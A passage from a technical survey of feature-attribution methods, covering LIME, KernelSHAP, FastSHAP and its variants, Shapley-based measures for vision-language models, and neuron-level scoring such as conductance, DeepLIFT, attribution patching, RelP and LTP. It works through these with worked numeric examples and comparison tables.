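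P2P, Vandenhirtz and Vogt's method, divides each image into about 100 regions of similar pixels and keeps or hides whole regions. It reveals more of the image until the predictor reaches a chosen level of certainty. On the same photographs, 47% of the area it selected lay on the object, compared with 33% for REAL-X and 25% for a random selection. Its accuracy was 89.5%, against 84.0% for REAL-X. Vandenhirtz and Vogt think REAL-X does worse because its predictor, trained on random masks, can't adapt to the selector's structured masks. That inability also protects REAL-X from leakage. P2P trains its selector and predictor together and blacks out the hidden regions, so its design doesn't prevent the selector from encoding the answer in its choice of regions. However, its focus on the object suggests that it doesn't rely heavily on arbitrary background regions.

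Vandenhirtz and Vogt also found that continuous masks can hide very little. COMET, another method from 2025, dims unimportant pixels instead of removing them. When they inverted its masks, so that the supposedly unimportant pixels were the bright ones, accuracy fell only from 88.4% to 88.0%. A network can still use a dimmed pixel because dimming only rescales its value. Hide&Seek's mixing is safer because the random value obscures the original.

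A 2024 method by Oosterhuis and colleagues restricts the selector instead of the predictor. As Vandenhirtz and Vogt describe it, the method selects features step by step, and at each step the selector receives only the features already selected, so its choices can't leak information about the features that remain hidden.

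## LIME, KernelSHAP and networks trained to predict Shapley values

Like L2X, LIME and KernelSHAP need only a model's outputs, but they return signed scores for the features, while L2X returns only a set of features. Both run the model on many copies of the input with different features removed, then fit an additive formula to the results.

### LIME's local linear fit

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The method first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. A list z′ of ones and zeros records which parts a copy of the input keeps. LIME draws many such lists at random, removes the parts marked 0 (in photographs, it greys them out) and runs the model f on each resulting copy z. It then fits a linear function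 g(z′) = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢz′ᵢ by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

The sum runs over the copies. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original input x. D is the distance between a copy and x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. Ω limits the explanation to K parts. A Lasso regression, which sets most coefficients to zero, chooses the parts, and a second regression computes their coefficients, which are the attribution scores.

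Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no patch is responsible, so greying out patches won't reveal the reason. The linear fit can also be poor if the model is strongly nonlinear near the input. Users can check the fit by measuring how well g reproduces the model's outputs on the copies.

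### KernelSHAP and the Shapley weighting

LIME leaves the user to choose the weights. KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed in 2017, uses the weights that make the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values (average effects over all orders of adding the features). With v(S) as the output when only the features in S are present, it minimises

Σ_S w(S) · (v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ)², with w(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)],

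where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The scores φᵢ must also add up to v(all) − v(∅), which is completeness. The formula for w(S) divides by zero for the empty set and the full set. They have, in effect, infinite weight, and the completeness constraint takes their place.

Suppose a model with three features outputs 6 if features 1 and 2 are both present, and adds 3 if feature 3 is present. For LIME, let D² be the number of removed features and σ = 1.

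| Features present | Output | KernelSHAP weight | LIME weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Infinite | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | ⅓ | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0 | ⅓ | 0.14 |
| 3 | 3 | ⅓ | 0.14 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | ⅓ | 0.37 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | ⅓ | 0.37 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | ⅓ | 0.37 |
| All | 9 | Infinite | 1 |

KernelSHAP gives each feature a score of 3. LIME, fit to all eight rows without a limit on the number of features, gives scores of about 4.4, 4.4 and 3. With a very small σ, LIME's first two scores approach 6, the drop in output when either feature is removed from the full input. With a very large σ, they approach 3. The credit an interaction receives therefore depends on the user's choice of σ. LIME's scores also don't necessarily add up to the change in the output.

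With three features, KernelSHAP gives equal weight to the six subsets other than the empty and full sets. With ten, it gives a weight of 0.1 to each subset of one or nine features, but only 0.0014 to each subset of five. Nearly empty and nearly full subsets get the most weight because they show the effect of a single feature most clearly.

### Different random seeds, different scores

When there are many features, KernelSHAP can't run the model on every subset, so it draws subsets at random, with probabilities proportional to w(S), and solves the regression for those. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the estimated Shapley values depend on which subsets are drawn, using a BERT model fine-tuned to classify restaurant reviews.

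With 200 subsets per review, the word rankings from two runs had an average correlation of 0.16 and shared about one of their top five words. The correlation rose to 0.37 with 2,000 subsets and 0.63 with 8,000. Rankings were less stable for longer texts. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME has a similar weakness, since it also samples copies of the input.

### Three ways to remove a feature

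Taking more samples can't determine what it means to remove a feature. Covert and colleagues describe 26 explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it examines and how it summarises each feature's influence.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME for images | Fixed value | Prediction | Linear fit |
| LIME for tables | Random replacement values | Prediction | Linear fit |
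| KernelSHAP | Marginal draws | Prediction | Shapley values |
| L2X | Surrogate trained on masked inputs | Loss relative to the model's own output | Best subset |

There are three common definitions of v(S). In the formulas below, x_S stands for the features that stay and X_R for the ones removed:

- Fixed value: v(S) = f(x_S, x⁰_R), where x⁰ is a reference.
- Marginal draw: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], with X_R drawn from the data regardless of x_S.
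- Conditional draw: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S], with X_R drawn only from cases that match x_S.

Take two features that are each 1 half of the time and agree in 90% of cases. The model simply outputs the first feature and ignores the second. For the input (1, 1), the three definitions give:

| Removal | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
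| Fixed value of 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal draw | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional draw | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The scores in each row are correct Shapley values. The first two rows differ because the fixed value compares the input with zeros, while the marginal draw compares it with the average case. In the last row, feature 2 gets credit because it predicts feature 1. If feature 2 is 1, feature 1 is probably also 1, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

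Covert and colleagues argue for conditional removal because it is the only one of these approaches consistent with the standard rules of probability. It also avoids unrealistic inputs. When feature 1 is 1, feature 2 is 0 in only 10% of cases, but a marginal draw produces the combination (1, 0) half of the time. Enouen and Liu (2025) also consider only conditional removal in *InstaSHAP*. They think the other two approaches overemphasise the model's algebra at the expense of the statistical structure of the data.

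Sometimes, though, the user wants to know which inputs the model's formula uses. An auditor may ask whether a loan model uses the applicant's postcode. If the model ignores postcodes, a marginal or fixed-value score for postcode would be zero, but a conditional score could be well above zero because postcodes correlate with income.

### FastSHAP

KernelSHAP solves a new regression for every input. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, instead train one network, an amortised explainer, to output the scores φᵢ(x; θ) directly, where θ stands for its weights. They don't need a training set of true Shapley values, because they put the explainer's output into KernelSHAP's regression error and average over inputs:

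loss(θ) = E_x E_S [ (v_x(S) − v_x(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ(x; θ))² ].

Each training step draws inputs and, for each one, random subsets of its features with probabilities proportional to w(S). For classifiers, the loss also averages over the classes. If the explainer is flexible enough, has enough data and satisfies completeness, the loss is lowest when it outputs the exact Shapley values. In their tests on tabular data, Jethani and colleagues drew 32 to 64 subsets per input and paired each with its complement, which makes the updates less noisy.

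A second network, the surrogate, computes the values v_x(S). It receives inputs whose missing features are replaced with a special mask value, and it learns to reproduce the original model's class probabilities on the full input. Its best prediction from partial information is the model's average output over all inputs that share the visible values, so an ideal surrogate performs conditional removal. The surrogate resembles the REAL-X predictor, whose masks are also independent of the input. Instead of using a surrogate, FastSHAP can replace missing features with fixed values or marginal draws.

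To enforce completeness, the method divides any shortfall equally among the features:

φᵢ ← φᵢ + (1/d) · [v(all) − v(∅) − Σⱼ φⱼ].

In the three-feature example, suppose the explainer predicts 2, 3 and 1. These add up to 6 instead of 9, so each score rises by 1, giving 3, 4 and 2. The total squared error falls from 5 to 2. Jethani and colleagues proved that the correction always brings the scores as a whole closer to the true values, though a single score can get worse, as the second one does here. Alternatively, the training loss can include a penalty for the shortfall.

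On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per input to match FastSHAP's accuracy, and the best sampling method needed 200 to 500. Jethani and colleagues approximated the true Shapley values for these tests by running KernelSHAP until it converged.

That would have been too slow for images, so they ranked regions by score and tested the effect of removing or keeping the top ones. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, removing regions in FastSHAP's order lowered average accuracy to 0.42, compared with 0.54 for KernelSHAP with the same kind of surrogate. When they kept the top regions, average accuracy was higher with KernelSHAP (0.86) than with FastSHAP (0.78). Both methods estimate the same Shapley values, so we can't tell from these tests which estimates are more accurate. The image version of FastSHAP omitted the completeness correction.

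### Errors on unusual inputs

The guarantee for FastSHAP covers only inputs like those it trained on. KernelSHAP runs the model on variations of the input it is explaining, so its estimates improve with more samples. A trained explainer relies on patterns from other inputs, so if a review contains a rare word that reverses the model's prediction, the explainer may give that word the small score that rare words usually received in training.

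Checking completeness won't reveal the mistake, because the correction makes the scores add up to the required total even when they are wrong. The surrogate can also fail on unusual inputs, and running KernelSHAP on it would then give wrong scores even after converging. A safer check is to run KernelSHAP on the original model for a sample of the new inputs, using the same definition of feature removal.

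To test their explainer on a new subject, Yang and colleagues trained it and a classifier on restaurant reviews, then applied both to sentences from film reviews. The explainer's rankings had a correlation of about 0.50 with those of a slow reference method, compared with 0.61 on restaurant reviews. KernelSHAP with 100 subsets reached 0.46 on the film sentences. Even so, they advise against explaining predictions on a new kind of data without checking first.

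They also suggest refining the explainer's scores with a few random orders of adding the words. On restaurant reviews, five orders raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.71. But five orders without the explainer gave 0.69, so the explainer contributed little by that point.

### FastSHAP on BERT

Yang and colleagues found FastSHAP unstable on BERT. The explainer and the model under study both had to fit in GPU memory, which left room for only one text at a time and 32 subsets per text. They had to lower the learning rate to 0.000001, and training took three days.

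The table gives rank correlations with the reference method, which averages over 25 random orders of adding the words. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, and the model judges whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second.

| Method | MNLI | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 subsets | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Yang and colleagues' explainer | 0.42 | 0.61 |
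| KernelSHAP, 2,000 subsets | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 subsets | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Reference method, run again | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Their explainer learned by ordinary regression on scores precomputed with the reference method. This gave it an advantage over FastSHAP, because the test used the same kind of score. Squared error would not have revealed FastSHAP's failure. On restaurant reviews, FastSHAP had a lower squared error than KernelSHAP with 2,000 subsets but ranked the words far worse.

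Yang and colleagues blame the small number of subsets, which they say trained the explainer to imitate an unreliable version of KernelSHAP. That may be only part of the reason. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) proved that an explainer can learn the right scores from very noisy estimates if they are correct on average. If the estimates for similar inputs are 2 and 4, the network learns 3, although the noise slows training. FastSHAP's random subsets add noise without changing the average of its updates, so noisy training on one text at a time is the more likely cause.

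Later work has mostly avoided the problem rather than solved it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) still gives the same account of FastSHAP on BERT, including the three days of training. *Stochastic Amortization* replaces FastSHAP's loss with ordinary regression on estimates that take little compute, and a recent method for much larger models does the same.

### Variants from 2025

*FW-Shapley* (Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian, 2025) changes the quantity that the explainer predicts. The Shapley value gives equal total weight to every subset size when averaging a feature's effects. FW-Shapley lets users emphasise small or large subsets, but its scores lose completeness. In a test that kept the top-ranked pixels, it scored 27% higher than FastSHAP on average and took the same 1.42 seconds per 1,000 images. This shows that the new weighting ranks pixels better on this test. It doesn't show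 that the network predicts its target more accurately, because the paper didn't compare the scores with exact values, which would have taken too long to compute.

*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViaSHAP, a model that computes a score for each feature and then adds up the scores to make its prediction. Completeness therefore holds automatically, and an extra loss term like FastSHAP's pushes the scores toward the model's true Shapley values. On tabular data, the scores were significantly closer to converged KernelSHAP values than those of a FastSHAP explainer trained for the same model. Across 25 datasets, the best version predicted about as well as XGBoost, a leading method for tabular data. But ViaSHAP can't explain an existing model, because the user has to replace that model with a new one.

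InstaSHAP also supplies its own scores. It trains a generalised additive model, a sum of separate functions of single features or small groups, so that its terms directly give the Shapley values. Enouen and Liu use this connection between additive models and Shapley values to show what Shapley values leave out. Any prediction splits into effects of single features and effects of combinations, and the Shapley value divides each combination's effect equally among its members. In the three-feature example, features 1 and 2 each get 3 from their joint effect of 6, the same scores they would get if each had added 3 by itself.

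Enouen and Liu propose testing whether an additive model of single features can match the accuracy of the original model. If it can, users can generally trust the original model's Shapley values. If it can't, interactions between features matter, and the Shapley values don't show them. For a classifier of bird photographs, the additive model was much less accurate than the original.

Passing the test isn't a full guarantee when features are correlated. The earlier model that outputs feature 1 is additive, yet conditional removal gives feature 2 a score of 0.2. Feature 1 alone raises the expected output by 0.5 and feature 2 alone by 0.4, but both together raise it by only 0.5. The overlap counts as an interaction of −0.4, which is split equally between the two features. Enouen and Liu's theorems allow for such cases, because an additive model can represent functions that contain such interactions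 when features are correlated.

### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images sometimes ignore the image. A model shown a banana that isn't yellow may still answer "yellow" because that is the usual answer. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to measure this tendency. The features are the words of the question and regions of the image. The value of a subset is how much closer it moves the model's answer to the answer the model would give from the text alone. A summary score combines the average for the words with the average for the image regions, and is higher when the text dominates.

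The explainer, Seq2SHAP, keeps FastSHAP's completeness correction but not its training loss. For each example, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues ran the model once on each of 512 subsets, stored the results and computed KernelSHAP estimates from them. They then trained the explainer on these estimates without keeping the large model in memory. Seq2SHAP takes the model's hidden activations as input, so unlike KernelSHAP it needs access to the model's internals.

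On Qwen3-VL-8B, a model much larger than BERT, Seq2SHAP took 0.13 seconds per example, and KernelSHAP with 1,500 subsets took 187 times as long. The two methods' summary scores correlated at 0.991 on held-out examples from one of the training datasets and at 0.989 on POPE, a dataset that wasn't used to train the explainer. Each example has one summary score, which averages over words and regions. Averaging can cancel errors in the individual scores, so these correlations don't show that each word's score is equally accurate.

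Higher summary scores predicted mistakes. On questions about images that contradict common sense, accuracy across nine models fell from 96% in the tenth of cases with the lowest scores to 15% in the tenth with the highest. The link was much weaker on ordinary questions. For Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen right one 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

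The method of removal also affected these scores. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues compared six ways of removing parts of the input on 100 examples, including blocking the model's attention to them, blacking out image regions and blurring them. The average summary score ranged from −0.33 to −0.61, but attention blocking ranked the examples much as the other five did, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. They also removed the whole image, which should leave the model with its text-only answer. Attention blocking came closest to that answer, with a divergence of 0.37. The divergence was 2.72 for black regions and 3.27 for grey ones, because the model still responds to a grey rectangle as an image.

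## Scoring internal neurons and learned features

Attribution methods can also score the neurons inside a network. These scores help researchers understand how a model reaches its predictions or choose which part of it to edit.

### Ablation

The most direct test of a neuron's influence is ablation. The experimenter overwrites the neuron's activation with a fixed value, lets the later layers recompute, and records how much the output changes. The fixed value is usually zero or the neuron's activation on a reference input, and the two can give very different results. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the actual input and 2 on the reference, and is connected to the output by a weight of 4. Setting it to zero lowers the output by 12, while setting it to its reference activation lowers the output by only 4, because the neuron also contributes 8 on the reference input.

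Ablation measures a neuron's effect instead of estimating it, but it needs a separate forward pass for every neuron. It can also miss important neurons when the network is redundant. Suppose the two inputs of the earlier saturated network, whose output stops rising at 1, are hidden neurons with activations of 1. Each neuron appears unimportant because ablating it alone leaves the output at 1, even though ablating both lowers the output to 0. Testing every pair would reveal this redundancy, but 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs.

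In language models, later components sometimes mask a component's role in a similar way, by compensating when an experimenter changes it. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that the measured effect can then differ greatly from the component's direct contribution to the output.

### Conductance

A neuron's activation is a poor score by itself. The activation of a ReLU neuron is never negative, so it can't show whether the neuron raised or lowered the output. Multiplying it by the gradient gives the score a sign but fails under saturation. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) proposed conductance, the part of an integrated-gradients attribution that passes through a given neuron.

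By the chain rule, each derivative of the output F that integrated gradients averages between the reference x⁰ and the input x is a sum over the neurons of any hidden layer. Conductance keeps only the term for one neuron y and adds it up over the input features:

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα.

The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x⁰), so completeness holds at every layer.

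Dhamdhere and colleagues found this formula slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that it simplifies. As α goes from 0 to 1, feature i changes at the rate xᵢ − xᵢ⁰, so the sum of (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) · ∂y/∂xᵢ over the features is the rate at which y itself changes. This gives

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα ≈ Σₖ (∂F/∂y)ₖ · (yₖ − yₖ₋₁),

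where k numbers the steps along the line. At each step, the software multiplies the output's derivative with respect to the neuron by the change in the neuron's activation since the previous step. Conductance is therefore the same as integrated gradients on the hidden layer, following the path that the layer's activations take as the input moves in a straight line.

That path is often bent. The earlier network g has hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and its output is ReLU(h₁ − h₂). On the input (3, 1), h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and the output is 1. On the reference (0, 0), all three are 0. Halfway along the line from the reference to the input, both hidden neurons are at 0.5 and the output is still 0. Over the second half, h₁ rises by 1.5 and h₂ by 0.5. The output's derivative is 1 with respect to h₁ and −1 with respect to h₂, so their conductances are 1.5 and −0.5.

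| Method | h₁ | h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation to the reference activation | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Conductance | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Gradient × difference-from-reference | 2 | −1 | 1 |

As with the interventions on VMamba, the ablation effects don't add up to the output's change, which is 1 here.

### Tests of conductance and DeepLIFT

Dhamdhere and colleagues scored the filters of an image classifier, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions. For each of 100 images, they ablated, one at a time, the ten filters with the highest conductance. The effects of these ablations had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance, 0.92 with gradient×activation and 0.07 with activation alone.

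They dismiss the 0.92 as an artefact, because ablating one filter at a time is much like taking a derivative. That explains the result, but gradient×activation still predicted the effect of a single ablation better than conductance did. Conductance was better at choosing filters that characterise a class. Simple classifiers distinguishing five classes reached 69% accuracy with a few filters chosen by conductance, against 57% with a few chosen by gradient×activation. With more filters, the gap narrowed to 88% against 84%.

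The number of important filters depended on the network. In the image classifier, ablating 3.7 of the 5,484 filters was enough, on average, to change the predicted class. A review sentiment classifier was more redundant, with relatively many influential filters for each input. Nearly all of its filters supported only positive or only negative predictions, and a few responded mainly to negations such as "not bad".

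Shrikumar and colleagues compared conductance with DeepLIFT on the digit classifier from their 2017 paper. In each convolutional layer, they took the 10% of neurons that differed most from their reference activations and reset them all at once. They then compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. The table gives the mean absolute error, where lower is better, and the running time.

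| Method | Error, first layer | Error, second layer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 s |
| Gradient × difference-from-reference | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale and RevealCancel | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 s |

The first four rows have nearly the same errors, so neither comparison with a reference nor integration along a path helped much on these digits. The improvement came from RevealCancel, as it did when the same group scored pixels. DeepLIFT's speed advantage is partly due to the software. Shrikumar and colleagues say that better batching would make conductance faster, and ten times as many steps took only about twice as long.

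### Attribution patching

Researchers who study language models usually take the replacement activation from a second prompt, a technique called activation patching. For example, they run a model on a prompt that asks which country Barcelona is in, then on the same prompt with Beijing instead. They then rerun the Barcelona prompt, replace one component's activation with its value from the Beijing prompt, and measure how much less likely the answer "Spain" becomes. Activation patching is therefore ablation to a reference activation, with the second prompt as the reference.

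It also needs a forward pass for every component. Counting each neuron separately at each token, Kramár and colleagues put the number of neurons at 2.7 billion for Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects together. If a component's activation is a on the actual prompt and a⁰ on the reference prompt, the estimate is

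change in output ≈ (a⁰ − a) · ∂F/∂a,

with the derivative taken at the actual prompt. A neuron that would go from 3 to 1, with a derivative of 0.5, gets an estimate of −1. The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to score individual neurons, and explains that a neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the two prompts and the prediction is sensitive to that difference.

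The term a⁰ − a is DeepLIFT's difference-from-reference with the sign reversed. DeepLIFT multiplies this difference by a multiplier, while attribution patching multiplies it by the ordinary derivative. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) notes that the attribution patching formula is essentially the version of gradient×input with a reference that the 2017 DeepLIFT paper gives. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) likewise describes attribution patching as a rediscovery of gradient×input under a new name.

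However, DeepLIFT divides the whole change in the output among the neurons, while attribution patching predicts the effect of replacing one neuron's activation. In network g, replacing h₁ with its reference activation lowers the output by 1. Attribution patching predicts a fall of 2, because its straight-line estimate continues below zero, where the ReLU is flat.

Such errors are common in practice. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scored the connections between components and compared the estimates with measured effects. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation and were on average about twice as large as the measured effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied the method to π0.5, a model that controls robots, and found no significant correlation between estimates and measurements (r = 0.089). For one kind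 of change to the instruction, the estimate was strongly positive but the measured effect was negative.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error on GPT-2, an older language model, which makes targeted repairs attractive. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) flags the attention heads (the separate attention units within a layer) whose estimates look unreliable and recomputes only those estimates, using a second-order term to account for the output's curvature.

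### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues identified two ways attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation in the softmax that computes attention weights. With two tokens to choose from, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid of the difference between their match scores. If that difference is 8 on the actual prompt, the first token's attention weight is 0.9997 and the derivative is about 0.0003. Attribution patching then estimates that a key that moves the difference to −2 would change the weight by −10 × 0.0003, or about −0.003. The weight actually falls to 0.12, a change of −0.88.

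The remedy is to recompute the softmax with the replaced query or key and multiply the actual change in the attention weights by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also uses the actual change across a nonlinear function. Correcting all queries and keys this way takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other failure is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4, for a total of 1. If the linear estimate overstates the indirect effect by 25%, giving −5, the component appears to have no effect.

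To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues run one backward pass per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 5 instead of 0. The method that combines both fixes is called AtP∗.

On Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model, many of the overlooked components were queries and keys, and the softmax correction recovered most of them. The repeated backward passes helped with a few neurons. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is what cancellation would produce. Averaging over many pairs of prompts made the repeated passes less useful, since effects that cancel on one pair may not cancel on another.

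Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking components by their attribution patching estimates, then measuring the top ones with activation patching. This removes components that scored too high but doesn't recover those that scored too low. To check for missed components, they patch random groups of the remaining ones and compare groups that include a given component with groups that don't. The comparison gives a statistical upper limit on how large an effect the ranking could have missed.

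### Repairs based on integrated gradients and LRP

Hanna and colleagues instead compute the gradient at five points interpolated between the two prompts' embeddings, then multiply the average by the difference in activation. A component can therefore receive a score even if its gradient is zero on the actual prompt. Their method differs slightly from conductance, which multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation at that step. In network g, with enough steps, h₁ has an average gradient of 0.5 and an activation difference of 2, so it scores 1. The score for h₂ is −0.5. These scores don't add up to the change in the output, but the score for h₁ matches the effect of ablating it.

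They tested the method on the 32,491 connections in the small version of GPT-2, using six tasks such as matching a verb to its subject. On every task, its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with activation patching, higher than that of plain attribution patching. The improvement came from ranking the most important connections correctly. The ranking of all the connections was less accurate overall, and the average error wasn't consistently smaller.

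This mattered when Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of connections that reproduce a behaviour by themselves. On the verb task, plain attribution patching missed the connection from the input embeddings to the first feed-forward layer, and its circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections. The version with averaged gradients included that connection. But on indirect object identification, where the model must work out which of two people receives an object, circuits from both versions recovered only about 60% of the model's performance, while those based on activation patching quickly exceeded 80%.

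*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from LRP. The forward pass stays the same. As in AttnLRP, the backward pass holds the normalisation scale fixed and splits relevance equally at gates. It also replaces the derivative of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. Like attribution patching, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

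The table gives correlations with activation patching over 100 prompt pairs for indirect object identification. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output.

| Model | Feed-forward outputs: plain / RelP | Residual stream: plain / RelP | Attention outputs: plain / RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 |
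| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 |

RelP helped most with feed-forward outputs in GPT-2. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, it was still better than plain attribution patching, but its estimates were no longer close to the measured effects. Kramár and colleagues had expected a linear estimate to work worst for coarse components such as feed-forward outputs, so RelP's gains could be smaller for single neurons. However, *Matryoshka attribution* cites later work that found RelP effective for locating influential neurons.

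It isn't clear which of RelP's changes matters most. Nanda had suspected that layer normalisation caused the poor estimates on the residual stream. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested versions of GPT-2 without layer normalisation and concluded that other nonlinearities were probably responsible. RelP changes how the backward pass treats both the normalisation and the activation functions, so its results don't separate the effects of the two changes.

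### Layer-wise Target Propagation

All these variants need a second prompt, and the choice of prompt affects the result much as the choice of reference does for DeepLIFT. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that different contrasting prompts for the same task can lead to different circuits. Its method instead uses paraphrases of a prompt and looks for directions that their gradients share.

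*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a method, LTP, that needs only the original prompt. LTP starts with the vector the model uses to compute the target token's logit and carries it backward through the layers. The score of a token or component is the dot product of its own vector with the backward vector that reaches its position. In attention, half of the backward signal goes through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys. LTP uses AttnLRP's rule for the softmax and, like RelP, the ratio of output to input for activation functions.

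Jantsch and colleagues tested LTP on Llama-3.1-8B. For input tokens, they measured the probability of the correct answer when only the top-scoring tokens remained and subtracted the probability when those tokens were removed, so a higher number is better.

| Dataset | LTP | Integrated gradients | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual sentences | 28.1 | 14.6 | 19.6 (attention in the last layer) |
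| Questions about a passage | 74.8 | 61.6 | 72.4 (average attention) |
| Film reviews | 30.2 | 11.1 | 11.9 (attention in the last layer) |

LTP's lead was largest on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. The comparison left out AttnLRP, the method most similar to LTP, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage is new.

The same kind of test on attention heads and neurons gave mixed results. On the factual sentences, LTP scored 123.5 and attribution patching 81.4. On indirect object identification, LTP scored 86.9 and attribution patching 84.4, but simply ranking attention heads by activation size scored 92.9. A score above 100 means that the selected components gave the correct answer a higher probability than the full model did. This can happen when a method leaves out components that lower that probability, so a higher score doesn't always mean that the selection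 represents the model better.

Comparing LTP directly with activation patching is more informative. Across the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, LTP's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the effects measured by patching on indirect object identification, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 heads had almost no effect, so their order was nearly arbitrary. LTP explains a single logit, so it misses heads that help the right answer by lowering the logits of competing answers.

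### Shapley values for sparse-autoencoder features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its score hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activations as a much longer list of learned features. Only a few of these features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning. Attribution methods can score these features the same way they score neurons.

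In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this on the small version of GPT-2 in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They took features from its seventh layer and trained two classifiers, called probes, to predict from them whether a film review was positive. One probe was linear and the other was a small network. They calculated each feature's SHAP score for each probe's output, using DeepSHAP for the small network. They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how the logit of "wonderful" changed relative to that of "awful".

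The size of a feature's score had a rank correlation with the size of its effect of 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the network probe. For direction, meaning whether the feature pushed toward "wonderful" or "awful", the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically significant. Integrated gradients did no better. On the network probe, the attribution methods correlated much more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the features' effects, so agreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them is right.

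The mismatch arises partly because the scores explain the probe, while the measurements concern GPT-2. A feature can help a probe classify sentiment even if GPT-2's later layers make little use of it.

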